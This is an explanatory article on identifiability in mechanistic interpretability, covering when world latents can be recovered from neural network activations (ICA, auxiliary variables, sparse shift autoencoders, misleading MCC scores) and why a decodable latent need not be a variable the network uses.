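# Recovering World Latents from Activations and Recovering a Network's Own Computational Variables

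## Background: latents, inputs, activations and the two questions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers, then uses arithmetic to transform that list through a series of layers until it produces an output. The designers choose the general form of the arithmetic and the training procedure. Training then sets the specific values the arithmetic uses, and nobody writes down what the intermediate numbers stand for.

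*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces interest in what activations represent back to the 1980s and earlier. It describes a wave of work between 2016 and 2019 that extracted properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length from a layer's activations. People use the word "represents" when asking two different questions: how the activations relate to the world that produced the input, and how they relate to the output that the network goes on to compute.

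### From the world to the output

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of a single object in the middle of the frame. The object is red or blue, and it is a square or a circle. Colour and shape are the *world latents*, the factors in the process that generated the data. We write them as z = (c, s), where c is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and s is 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. A drawing program turns z into a grid of pixels, the input x. The function it computes is called the *mixing function* g because a single pixel can depend on more than one latent. For example, a pixel where a square's corner would be depends on both colour and shape.

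The network takes over from there. Its early layers compute the *activations* h from the pixels, and its remaining layers compute the output y from h:

$$z \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; x \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; h \;\xrightarrow{\;r\;}\; y$$

Here f is the network up to any chosen layer, and r is the rest of it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) split a language model in the same way, at one layer and one position in the text.

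Suppose that the network's task is to output 1 when exactly one of "red" and "square" is true. Red circles and blue squares get a 1, red squares and blue circles a 0. Suppose also that the chosen layer has only two neurons, and that after training they and the output obey

$$h_1 = c + s, \qquad h_2 = c - s, \qquad y = |h_2|.$$

Real layers have thousands of neurons and come with no such formula, but this toy is large enough for the definitions below.

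| Symbol | Meaning | In the toy | Does the researcher know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | world latents | colour and shape | sometimes, from labels |
| g | mixing function | the drawing program | almost never |
| x | input | the pixels | yes |
| f | network up to the chosen layer | pixels to two neurons | exactly |
| h | activations | the pair (h₁, h₂) | exactly |
| r | rest of the network | absolute value of h₂ | exactly |
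| y | output | 0 or 1 | yes |

A researcher with *white-box access* knows every weight and activation in a network and can change any of them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that in this sense we already have all the low-level causal facts about the network, and that we can measure and manipulate its parts with a precision we will never have for brains or economies. We still lack an account of the network that a human can follow.

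However, white-box access covers only the network f, which starts at the input x, and not the function g that produces x from the latents. A researcher who wrote the drawing program knows g. For photographs or text from the internet, nobody can write down the function that leads from the state of the world to the pixels or words, and nobody has a complete list of the latents. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, treats the generative process as unknown for this reason. The formula h₁ = c + s describes f and g together, so someone who has all the weights can compute h₁ for any picture but cannot write "c + s" without knowing how colour and shape turn into pixels.

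In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) combine the two steps into one map from generating factors to activations. They explicitly do not assume that these factors are the same as the concepts a researcher later abstracts from the activations.

### What it means to identify something

The equation a + b = 5 alone does not determine a and b, since 2 and 3 fit, and so do 1 and 4. If a − b = 1 as well, the only solution is a = 3, b = 2.

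A quantity is *identifiable* when only one answer fits the evidence and the assumptions. A set of answers that fit the evidence equally well is an *equivalence class*. If we know only that two numbers sum to 5, the class contains every pair (a, 5 − a), and solving the equation more carefully will not shrink it.

The statistical definition has the same shape. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, take a model with parameters θ, each setting of which gives a probability distribution P over possible observations. The model is identifiable if

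$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2,$$

so that two different settings never produce the same data distribution. Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a deviation of 2 therefore gives exactly the same coin as a mean of 2 with a deviation of 4, and a billion tosses will not separate them. The ratio is identifiable; μ and σ are not. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that this is a property of the model and that no choice of estimation method can repair it.

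Researchers rarely insist on a single answer, because some ambiguities do no harm. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of colour, which can be written as red-green-blue values or as hue, saturation and brightness without changing the picture. The order and units in which a method lists the latents usually don't matter either. Results in this area are therefore stated as "identifiable up to" some class of changes, and much of a result's meaning depends on that class. A result that holds up to reordering and rescaling keeps colour and shape separate, while one that holds up to any invertible linear map allows them to be mixed, as they are in h₁ and h₂. According to Joshi and colleagues, which class is acceptable depends on the intended use. Mixing the latents by an invertible linear map does not hurt a yes-or-no classifier, because a straight boundary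 stays straight, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires each latent to be separated from the others.

### Causal models, interventions and two ways of reading a layer

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables and often from random noise. A neural network is a structural causal model with no noise, and we can inspect all its rules. Such a model can also describe the world. For example, if a toy factory paints most of its squares red, shape is an input to the rule for colour.

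An *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. In the chain from z to y, we can intervene on either the world or the network. Repainting the red square blue is an intervention on the world. The pixels change, h goes from (2, 0) to (1, −1), and the output goes from 0 to 1. Overwriting h₂ with −1 while the picture still shows a red square is an intervention on the network. The output again becomes 1, but the activations are now (2, −1), which no picture in the set produces. White-box access lets us make unlimited interventions on the network but none on the world.

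An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, overwrites some of a network's activations with values the network itself produced on another input. As Sutter and colleagues describe it, the network runs on a *base* input and a *source* input, and both sets of activations are recorded. The chosen part of the source activations is copied into the base activations, and the network finishes the computation from there. With a blue circle as base and a red circle as source, the activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Copying the second neuron's source value into the base activations gives (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

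The documentation paper for the software library *pyvene* (2024) gives a language example. The base is "The capital of Spain is", the source is "The capital of Italy is", and the operation copies three of the many numbers that the early language model GPT-2 computes at the third token from the source run into the base run. Instead of a neuron or a group of neurons, researchers can also swap a *direction*, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. To do this, they re-express the activations in new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and convert back.

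A *probe* leaves the computation unchanged. Alain and Bengio introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) for a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a layer's activations, without affecting the network's own training. For colour in the toy, the probe needs only the weights ½ and ½, since (h₁ + h₂)/2 = c. A latent is *decodable* if some fitted function can predict it in this way. Training the probe requires h and labels for z, but not the rest of the network, r. For this reason, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) separates information that an observer can find in activations from information that the network causally uses.

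Probes require labels. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without them. It consists of an encoder φ that turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and a decoder ψ that rebuilds the activations from that list. In the form that Joshi and colleagues give, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \psi(\phi(h)) \rVert^2\big] + \lambda \lVert \phi(h) \rVert_1 ,$$

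where the left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises having many active entries. The hope is that each entry will turn out to mean something. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters. Neither z nor y appears in the formula, so a low value is not in itself an answer to either of the questions that follow.

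### The two questions, and a third

The **world-latent question** is whether the activations h = f(g(z)), together with assumptions about the latents and g, determine z up to simple transformations such as reordering and rescaling. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou (2026) asks a version of this question for supervised learning: when can a network trained on labels recover the true latent variables behind the data?

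The answer can be no for two reasons. The network may have discarded the information, for instance by giving red circles and blue squares identical activations. Or the activations may contain all the information without indicating which coordinates are the right ones. The toy's four pictures land at (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0), the corners of a tilted square. Colour and shape run along its sides, while the neurons run along its diagonals. A researcher with colour labels can recover colour by fitting a probe, but one without labels has only the four points, and needs a further assumption about how the latents vary to prefer the sides to the diagonals. When g can be any nonlinear function, even unlimited independent samples do not determine the latents without such assumptions.

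The **internal-variable question** is whether, for a given network and behaviour, only one set of internal variables meets a given standard of explanation. An internal variable is a quantity, carried by some part of the activations, that the network uses to compute its output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this the identifiability of explanation. It describes a mechanistic explanation as having a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the algorithm's place in the network. Two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A coarse account and a detailed account of the same mechanism do not conflict.

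The toy's task already allows two algorithms. The first computes "red but not square" and "square but not red", and outputs 1 if either holds. The second computes "at least one of the two" and "both", and outputs 1 if at least one holds and both do not. They agree on all four pictures, so their outputs can't distinguish them, but interchange interventions might. With a blue circle as base and a red square as source, copying over only "at least one" changes the second algorithm's output from 0 to 1. In the first algorithm, both variables are false for both pictures, so no swap changes anything. One can therefore test which algorithm responds to interventions as the network does, a relation called *causal abstraction*. The internal-variable question is whether that test, or any stricter one, rules out all but one candidate algorithm.

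The **retraining question** is whether two networks trained separately, from different random starting points, arrive at the same representation up to some simple transformation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) poses this question for pairs of models whose outputs are nearly alike. This question, too, is called identifiability, which causes much confusion. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) split the term in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. *Statistical* identifiability means that training gives consistent representations from run to run, and *structural* identifiability means that those representations match the latents that generated the data. Reizinger and colleagues draw much the same distinction with the words *relative* and *absolute*.

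Agreement between training runs is a weaker property than recovery of the world latents, because a hundred networks could all discard shape in the same way and still match one another perfectly. Agreement also doesn't settle the question about internal variables, which concerns a single network with fixed weights. If two conflicting algorithms both fit that network, they also fit an identical copy of it, so comparing the copies can't show which one the network uses.

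### Who needs which answer

Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each probe is a small classifier on activations the model already computes, so it takes far less compute than having another language model read every prompt. Such a monitor depends on a modest part of the world-latent question. The activations have to determine one fact about the prompt, even for prompts unlike those in the training set, which is where Kramár and colleagues had most of their difficulty. The monitor does not require Gemini itself to rely on that fact when it composes a reply.

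The distinction between the two questions matters when explaining why Gemini replied as it did. "The model complied because it took the request to be harmless" gives an internal variable a causal role. Joshi and colleagues discuss the similar case of refusal. A probe that predicts refusals shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, and if changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect under the conditions tested. They argue that neither result justifies speaking of *the* refusal mechanism, since a different set of variables might account for the same results. Justifying a causal explanation of this kind requires an answer to the internal-variable question, which a more accurate probe does not help to provide.

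## When world latents can be recovered from activations

Developers can train a monitor for Gemini on labelled examples of the one fact it has to detect, but someone who wants to find all the latents behind a dataset has no labels for most of them and must work from the data alone. The mathematics of this problem goes back to the 1950s. A standard illustration is a room where several people are talking and several microphones each record a mixture of their voices. The aim is to recover the separate voices from the recordings.

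### Linear mixing and the bell curve

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) models the observations as x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the latents z are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one latent's value doesn't help predict another's. It searches for a matrix that turns x back into independent components.

Whether this works depends on how the latents vary. Suppose there are two, each following a standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is

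$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round. Now rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for Gaussians implies independence. So z′ is again a pair of independent standard Gaussians. If R is the rotation matrix, then Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz), so the matrix A with latents z gives the same distribution of data as the matrix ARᵀ with latents z′. But the two descriptions assign different latents to the same data point. If z = (1, 1), both latents are above average, but then z′ = (0, 1.41), and the first latent is exactly average. The same problem arises with rotations by angles other than 45 degrees. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this problem to classical factor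 analysis, where statisticians call it factor rotation.

Other distributions are not round. Two uniform latents fill a square, and rotating it gives a diamond whose coordinates are dependent, because near the top corner the horizontal coordinate must be close to the middle. The toy network with neurons h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s is similar. If colour and shape are independent and all four pictures are equally common, the neurons are uncorrelated but not independent, since h₂ must be 1 or −1 when h₁ is 1, and 0 when h₁ is 0 or 2. The coordinates are independent only along colour and shape, so ICA can recover both without labels.

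As the central limit theorem suggests, a sum of independent variables tends to have a distribution closer to a bell curve than its parts do. For example, colour takes two values equally often, while c + s takes the values 0, 1 and 2 in the proportions 1:2:1, which is closer to a bell curve. ICA can therefore search for the directions along which the distribution of values looks least like a bell curve.

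Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a short proof. After a preliminary rescaling, we can take A to be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If a second set of components is also independent, its log-density is a sum of one-variable functions, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. Writing this out gives AᵀDA = D′, where D and D′ are diagonal and D holds the second derivatives of the latents' own log-densities. When the entries of D differ, its eigenvectors are unique up to order and sign, so A can only reorder the latents and flip their signs. A Gaussian's log-density is a parabola, which has the same second derivative everywhere, so if all the latents are Gaussian, D is a multiple of the identity and every rotation solves the equation. Moran and Aragam (2026) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that the result fails even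 if only two latents are Gaussian.

### Why independence fails under nonlinear mixing

Drawing programs and cameras map latents to images nonlinearly. If g can be any smooth invertible function, assuming that the latents are independent is no longer enough to determine them, whatever their distribution.

The mathematician Georges Darmois gave the basic construction in 1952. Given any two observed quantities, such as height and weight, we can compute each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so no information is lost, and the two qualify as independent components. But starting from height plus weight, or any other smooth combination, would give a different pair that also qualifies. Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the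 result in 1999.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a version that makes the damage explicit. For two or more independent latents with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps m such that m(z) has the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of m(z) depends on every coordinate of z. We can build one for the uniform square, which was safe under linear mixing. Let Φ be the function that turns a standard Gaussian value into its percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1. Convert each coordinate to a Gaussian with the inverse of Φ, rotate, and convert back:

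$$m(z) = \Phi\big(R\,\Phi^{-1}(z)\big).$$

The points m(z) still fill the square evenly, but m has moved (0.84, 0.84) to (0.50, 0.92). Applying g to z gives the same data x as applying g∘m⁻¹ to m(z). An algorithm given only x must therefore return the same answer whether the true latents are z or m(z), so it is wrong in at least one case.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They compared six methods for learning a *disentangled* representation, in which each coordinate follows one latent, and ran every setting with 50 random seeds. The seed and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They leave open the possibility of recovery, since real data may have structure that excludes the alternatives, but researchers have to specify that structure.

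### Assumptions that restore an answer

In Moran and Aragam's general description, a change of coordinates m leaves the fit unchanged if g∘m⁻¹ is still an allowed mixing function and m(z) still has an allowed distribution. The set of all such m is the equivalence class. To shrink it, we have to restrict the mixing functions or the distributions, or collect richer data.

One kind of richer data is an *auxiliary variable* u, such as the time of a recording or the person it came from. The assumption is that the latents are independent for each value of u, but that their distributions change with u. In the version that Hyvärinen and colleagues work through, the log-density of an observation is

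$$\log p(x \mid u) = \sum_i \big[b_i(z_i) + \lambda_i(u)\, q_i(z_i)\big] + \log\lvert\det J(x)\rvert,$$

where the λs are the only part that depends on u, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse of g. If we subtract the same expression for a reference value of u, the terms b and J cancel. What remains is a weighted sum of the q's. With enough different values of u, these sums determine the functions q(z) up to a linear map, and linear ICA then removes the linear map. The answer is z up to reordering and a separate function of each latent. That function can lose information. In the simplest models q is a square, so a latent of 2 looks the same as a latent of −2.

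Interventions on the latents can also make them recoverable. Moran and Aragam report a 2023 result by Buchholz and colleagues for Gaussian latents that affect one another linearly. If an experimenter intervenes on each latent in turn, cutting it off from its usual causes, the data determine every latent up to order and scale, as well as which latents cause which, even if the mixing is nonlinear. Recovering the causal graph requires at least one intervention per latent, even when the mixing is linear. These are interventions on the world, so white-box access to a network does not let an experimenter perform them.

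Pairs of observations are often easier to get. For example, images of the same object from two cameras share some latents and differ in others. Such pairs can be used to separate the shared latents from the rest as a block, though latents inside the block may stay mixed. If the pairs differ in only a few latents at a time, a stronger result is possible under linear mixing. Labels are another source of information, and the one most networks train on.

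| Assumption | Main condition | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Independent latents, linear mixing | at most one Gaussian latent | order, sign and scale |
| Independent latents, any smooth mixing | none | almost everything |
| Auxiliary variable | each latent's distribution changes enough with u | order, and a function of each latent |
| Interventions on latents | one clean intervention per latent; Gaussian latents with linear causal rules | order and scale |
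| Two views of the same thing | some latents stay the same | mixing within blocks |
| Sparse changes in pairs | linear mixing; any latent sometimes changes without any given other | order and scale |
| Labels | wide enough layer; log-odds of labels linear in z | a linear map, and anything irrelevant to the labels |

### From inputs to activations

These theorems concern observations x = g(z). They also apply to a layer's activations h = f(x), with h replacing x and f∘g replacing g, provided that f∘g meets their conditions. The proofs are the same whether a camera alone mixes the latents or a network then mixes them further. Usually f∘g must be one-to-one on the latents of interest, so the network can't have discarded any of them. Some theorems also require f∘g to be linear, which we can either assume or show to result from training.

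Zhou takes the first route in *Complete or Sparse* for networks that learn to classify. The assumption is that the latents determine the odds of each label through weighted sums, p(y | z) = softmax(W\*z), where softmax converts the sums into probabilities. Let n′ be the rank of W\*, the number of independent combinations of latents that matter for the labels, and let m be the number of neurons in the layer just before the final linear readout U. If m ≥ n′, a perfectly trained network with unlimited data satisfies

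$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*,$$

where ν(z) is a component that has no effect on the readout. The part that matters for the labels is linear in the latents, even though the network could have bent it in countless ways. If m < n′, the best encoder is in general nonlinear and linear recovery fails.

Recovering Az is weaker than recovering z. If the labels depend on two combinations of five latents, for example, Az contains only those two combinations. Zhou adds assumptions to recover individual latents, and these assumptions differ between two accounts of where the data come from.

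In the *generative* account, the label comes first, as when a person decides to write a seven and then writes it. The latents are non-negative and, for each label, exponentially distributed. If the layer has the same number of neurons as latents, its activations are all non-negative, and training favours small activations, then each neuron's activation equals one latent times a positive constant.

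In the *discriminative* account, the latents produce the data, and an annotator then labels it. Here the theorem requires that the latents be sparse, with at most k non-zero at once, and that any two such patterns remain distinguishable after compression. For example, suppose three latents feed two measurements, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. The measurements (2, 2) could come from z = (2, 2, 0) or z = (0, 0, 2), but if only one latent can be active at a time, z must be (0, 0, 2). Zhou offers this as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders work.

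The threshold at m = n′ is clear in synthetic data. With n′ = 8 and widths from 2 to 10, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at every width tested below 8, and both fitted the labels almost perfectly from 8 up. Recovering individual latents without labels was harder. Zhou measured this with the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each true latent with one learned coordinate and averages the absolute correlations. Sparse dictionary learning, the older family of methods behind sparse autoencoders, reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one latent was active at a time, but the score fell notably as more became active. This is a concern for language because a sentence presumably involves many latents at once.

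Real networks and brains have no known true latents to compare with, so Zhou tests whether the most interpretable neurons have close counterparts in other systems that learned from similar data, as they should if they have recovered a latent. Across four vision networks, neurons with higher interpretability scores did have closer counterparts, in all twelve directed comparisons. The pattern was weaker in three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, which Zhou ran on the 100,000 most frequent single words in Wikipedia. In the visual cortex of two macaques, with recordings from 110 and 58 neurons for 3,200 images, the correlations were 0.158 (p = 0.0986) and 0.135 (p = 0.312). Neither is significant at the 5% level, so the brain data add little evidence. The vision-network result is stronger but indirect, because networks could have similar neurons if they learned the same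 convenient summary of images, whether or not it matches the true latents.

### Agreement between runs

Nelson and colleagues separate these two possibilities with their terms *statistical* and *structural* identifiability, and they allow for an error ε in each. Let f₁ and f₂ be the encoders from two training runs, u the true latents, and k some transformation from an allowed class, such as rotations. Then

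$$\text{statistical: } \lVert f_1 - k \circ f_2 \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{structural: } \lVert k \circ f_1 - u \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Anyone with two trained networks can measure the first quantity. The second involves u.

Earlier theory showed that, under ideal conditions, training determines the last layer of a next-token predictor up to a linear map. Nelson and colleagues extend statistical identifiability to intermediate layers. They assume that the network's final outputs agree from run to run and that the layers in between don't stretch or squeeze distances much. The intermediate activations then agree up to a rotation or reflection and a shift, with an error that grows with the amount of stretching.

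They tested this on pairs of separately trained networks, measuring the average mismatch as a fraction of the diameter of the representation. For two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, the mismatch was 0.219 after only pairing up coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation and 0.131 after the best linear map. ICA picks its directions without access to the other network, and it achieved 25% of the improvement from the best rotation. It achieved 40% for two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18 and 59% in the best case, a pair of image models trained to fill in missing patches. So retraining gives similar representations, and ICA finds some of the directions they share, but much of the mismatch remains.

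Recovering the true latents from there requires an assumption about the world. Nelson and colleagues require independent non-Gaussian latents, a network that reconstructs its input perfectly, and a function g that roughly preserves distances. A white square sliding across a black frame satisfies the last condition, since every small step flips the same number of pixels. The condition also rules out the counterexample from the uniform square, because m stretches and squeezes distances without limit near the edges, so g and g∘m⁻¹ cannot both roughly preserve them.

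Nelson and colleagues ran ICA on an ordinary autoencoder, using four image datasets with known latents. This raised the average score for how far each coordinate follows a single latent from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE, a specialised method. These are best-case figures because they used the true latents to choose the best settings. The results therefore don't resolve the difficulty that Locatello and colleagues found in choosing a model without labels.

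They also tried ICA on a large model of microscope images of cells, to separate biology from differences between laboratory batches. A classifier, tested on batches it had not seen, used the model's representation to predict whether an experimenter had disrupted a given gene. For the gene MTOR, the classifier's score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.663 to 0.690 after standardising the representation and to 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation in place of ICA gave 0.679, which suggests that ICA's directions were better than arbitrary ones but does not show that they are the true biological latents.

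### Sparse shift autoencoders

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) base a method for language models on the second route, assuming that f∘g is linear. They model the activations after the final layer, at a text's last token, as h = Az, where z lists the concepts behind the text. Language probably has far more concepts than the layer has dimensions, so A has no inverse. They therefore work with pairs of texts. One of their examples pairs a description of a pretty, pink, round, matte frame with a description of an ugly, grey, round, metallic frame, which differ in three concepts out of five. Subtracting the activations gives Δh = AΔz. The concepts that the texts share cancel, so only the concepts that vary within pairs have to fit in the layer.

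A *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) learns a linear encoder r and decoder q that rebuild these differences while using few active entries:

$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta h - q(r(\Delta h)) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\Delta h) \rVert_0 \le \beta,$$

where the subscript 0 means counting the non-zero entries. Without the constraint, the solution gives the changes in the concepts up to an invertible linear map. With it, the solution gives them up to order and scale.

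In the toy network, turning a blue object red changes the two neurons by (1, 1), and turning a circle into a square changes them by (1, −1). Each change has two non-zero entries in terms of neurons but only one in terms of colour and shape. Joshi and colleagues prove that any description that still mixes concepts has more non-zero entries on average, so the sparsest exact description is the one that separates them. (Their theorem assumes that the changes vary continuously in size, unlike those in the toy network.) For this to work, for any two concepts, each must sometimes change without the other. If colour and shape always changed together, this method could not tell them apart.

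The guarantee applies to an idealised version of the method. It requires β to equal the true average number of changes and the encoder to have exactly one output per varying concept, and nobody knows either number for ordinary text. In practice Joshi and colleagues replace the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values, and give the encoder as many outputs as the layer has numbers. On Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B they report these MCC scores:

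| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope, a public set of ordinary SAEs | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Short biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The large advantage of SSAEs is on word pairs that the researchers built to have a known set of changes. On refusal, the difference is 0.01, well within the variation between runs, and a probe trained with labels does far better than either method. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that SSAEs are better in general. They suggest sampling pairs of prompts at random, which would make the data very easy to collect. But with enough random pairs, almost every concept will differ within at least one pair, and the layer is again too small to represent them all.

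### Scores that mislead

MCC is itself a questionable metric. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built encoders by hand so that they knew exactly how each one treated the latents, then scored them with the standard metrics.

Correlation between latents can raise MCC even when each neuron mixes them. Suppose two neurons compute 2c + s and c + 2s, where c is colour and s is shape. If the two latents are independent and have equal variance, MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.8, the same neurons score 0.98. In the experiments, encoders that mixed all the latents scored as high as 0.97. The SSAE's 0.90 on correlated concepts may therefore overstate how well it separates them, although correlation can't explain why ordinary SAEs scored so much lower on the same data.

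A second failure can occur even when the activations encode no latents. With many coordinates and few samples, some coordinates will correlate with anything by chance. Random numbers scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. *Who Guards the Guardians?* reports that the score is safe to use only with about ten or more samples per coordinate. By that limit, a layer with 4,096 coordinates would need about 41,000 labelled texts, but typical evaluations of language models use a few hundred.

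MCC also gives a perfect score to an encoder that keeps one latent and drops the other nine, since it is computed only over the matched pairs. An alternative metric, R², measures how well a probe can predict all the latents from the representation. It is lower when latents are missing and near zero when the representation is random numbers, but it can't distinguish a linear mixture from separate latents. It therefore suits theorems that guarantee recovery up to a linear map, but not those with stronger guarantees.

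Sometimes it is unclear which variables should be on the list of latents. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a resistor in a circuit, with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so temperature and current determine the other two. An encoder that recovers only temperature and current therefore loses no information, though including a coordinate for voltage as well would not be a mistake. None of the standard metrics reliably scores the shorter list as complete.

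### The premise about the world

All of these theorems assume that the data came from latents of a certain kind, which vary in a certain way and are mixed by a certain kind of function. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers can rarely verify such assumptions in practice and that most guarantees fail under even mild violations. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou identifies whether a true sparse process exists as the largest gap in the theory, and doubts that any amount of data could settle it. Nelson and colleagues make the same complaint about a well-known theorem on contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same input. The theorem assumes that the alterations spread evenly in all directions of latent space, which nobody can check without already having the latents.

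To check that two sentences of natural text differ in only a few concepts, we would need the list of concepts, which is what the method was supposed to provide. Data can show that some premises are false. For example, if the components that linear ICA returns are clearly dependent, the assumption of independent latents under linear mixing was false. Passing such a test doesn't establish the premise, because a process that satisfies it and one that violates it can generate identical data, as with the two accounts of the uniform square. Knowing the network's weights doesn't settle the question either, because they give us f exactly but the premise is about z and g.

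Zheng and colleagues study what can be recovered under weaker assumptions. If g is smooth and one-to-one, and the pattern of which latents affect which observations is sparse, they can still separate the latents that two observed variables share from those that affect only one. This modest result is useful for raw data but less so for activations, since if every neuron depends on every latent, all the latents are shared and there are no separate groups to recover.

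A researcher who has labels for a latent can check directly whether a method has found it. Unsupervised methods are appealing for latents that nobody has thought to label, but for those, researchers can trust the guarantee of recovery only as much as they trust its premise.

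## Why a readable latent need not be a variable the network uses

Labels can confirm that a latent is decodable from a layer, but they leave open what the later layers do with it. The smallest example has two independent world latents, a layer that keeps each in its own neuron, and an output that copies one of them:

$$h = (z_1, z_2), \qquad y = z_1.$$

A probe with weights 0 and 1 predicts z₂ perfectly. But the network doesn't use z₂, since no output changes when we delete it by setting the second neuron to zero on every input.

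Now suppose we leave the layer alone and rewire the output so that y = z₂. The rewired network uses z₂ and ignores z₁, but the layer's activations are the same as before on every input. Any method that takes only these activations and labels must give the same result for both networks, so it can't show which latent a network uses.

The toy network with h₁ = c + s, h₂ = c − s and y = |h₂| behaves similarly. Deleting h₁ leaves every output unchanged but makes colour impossible to decode, because red squares and blue circles then have identical activations. Training can leave such information in a layer because it penalises wrong outputs, and information that no later layer uses doesn't affect the output.

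Even when the network uses a latent, a probe can find the wrong direction for it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in their position paper on causal language, point out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions. If z₁ and z₂ are equal throughout the data, probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all predict z₁ perfectly, but the output depends only on z₁, the direction (1, 0). A more flexible probe doesn't help, because a probe that can compute any function could recover the latent from the pixels, before the network has done anything.

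### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers describe this problem as a difference between *features of the activations*, which compactly describe the numbers at a layer, and *features of the model*, which are the quantities the network uses in its computation. One way to define features of the model precisely is to choose the decomposition that gives the whole network the simplest causal graph, with as few connections as possible between features in adjacent layers. An SAE trained on a single layer receives only that layer's activations, so it can find features of the model only if they are also features of the activations. The two kinds of features can differ in several ways.

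Data often contain regularities that the network does not use. Suppose a network adds two activations, h₁ and h₂, and every point in the data lies on a circle, so that h = (cos t, sin t) for some angle t. The angle is a world latent. It can be decoded from the activations, and it describes them with one number instead of two. But the network adds h₁ and h₂, as it would for a point off the circle. If we overwrite the activations with (1, 1), the output is 2, whereas the largest sum any angle can give is about 1.41. No angle corresponds to (1, 1), so a description of the network in terms of the angle cannot predict this output.

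An SAE can also divide up a quantity differently from the network. For example, a layer's activations might trace a curve through ten dimensions. GPT-2 small has a similar curve for a token's position in the text. An SAE with 500 entries can approximate the curve by giving each short stretch its own entry, with only a few active at a time. The later layers might instead read the curve through 100 directions that distinguish positions coarsely along most of it but finely along the few stretches that matter for the output. Most of the SAE's entries and the network's directions would then have no counterpart in the other set, and the activations alone don't reveal which stretches matter.

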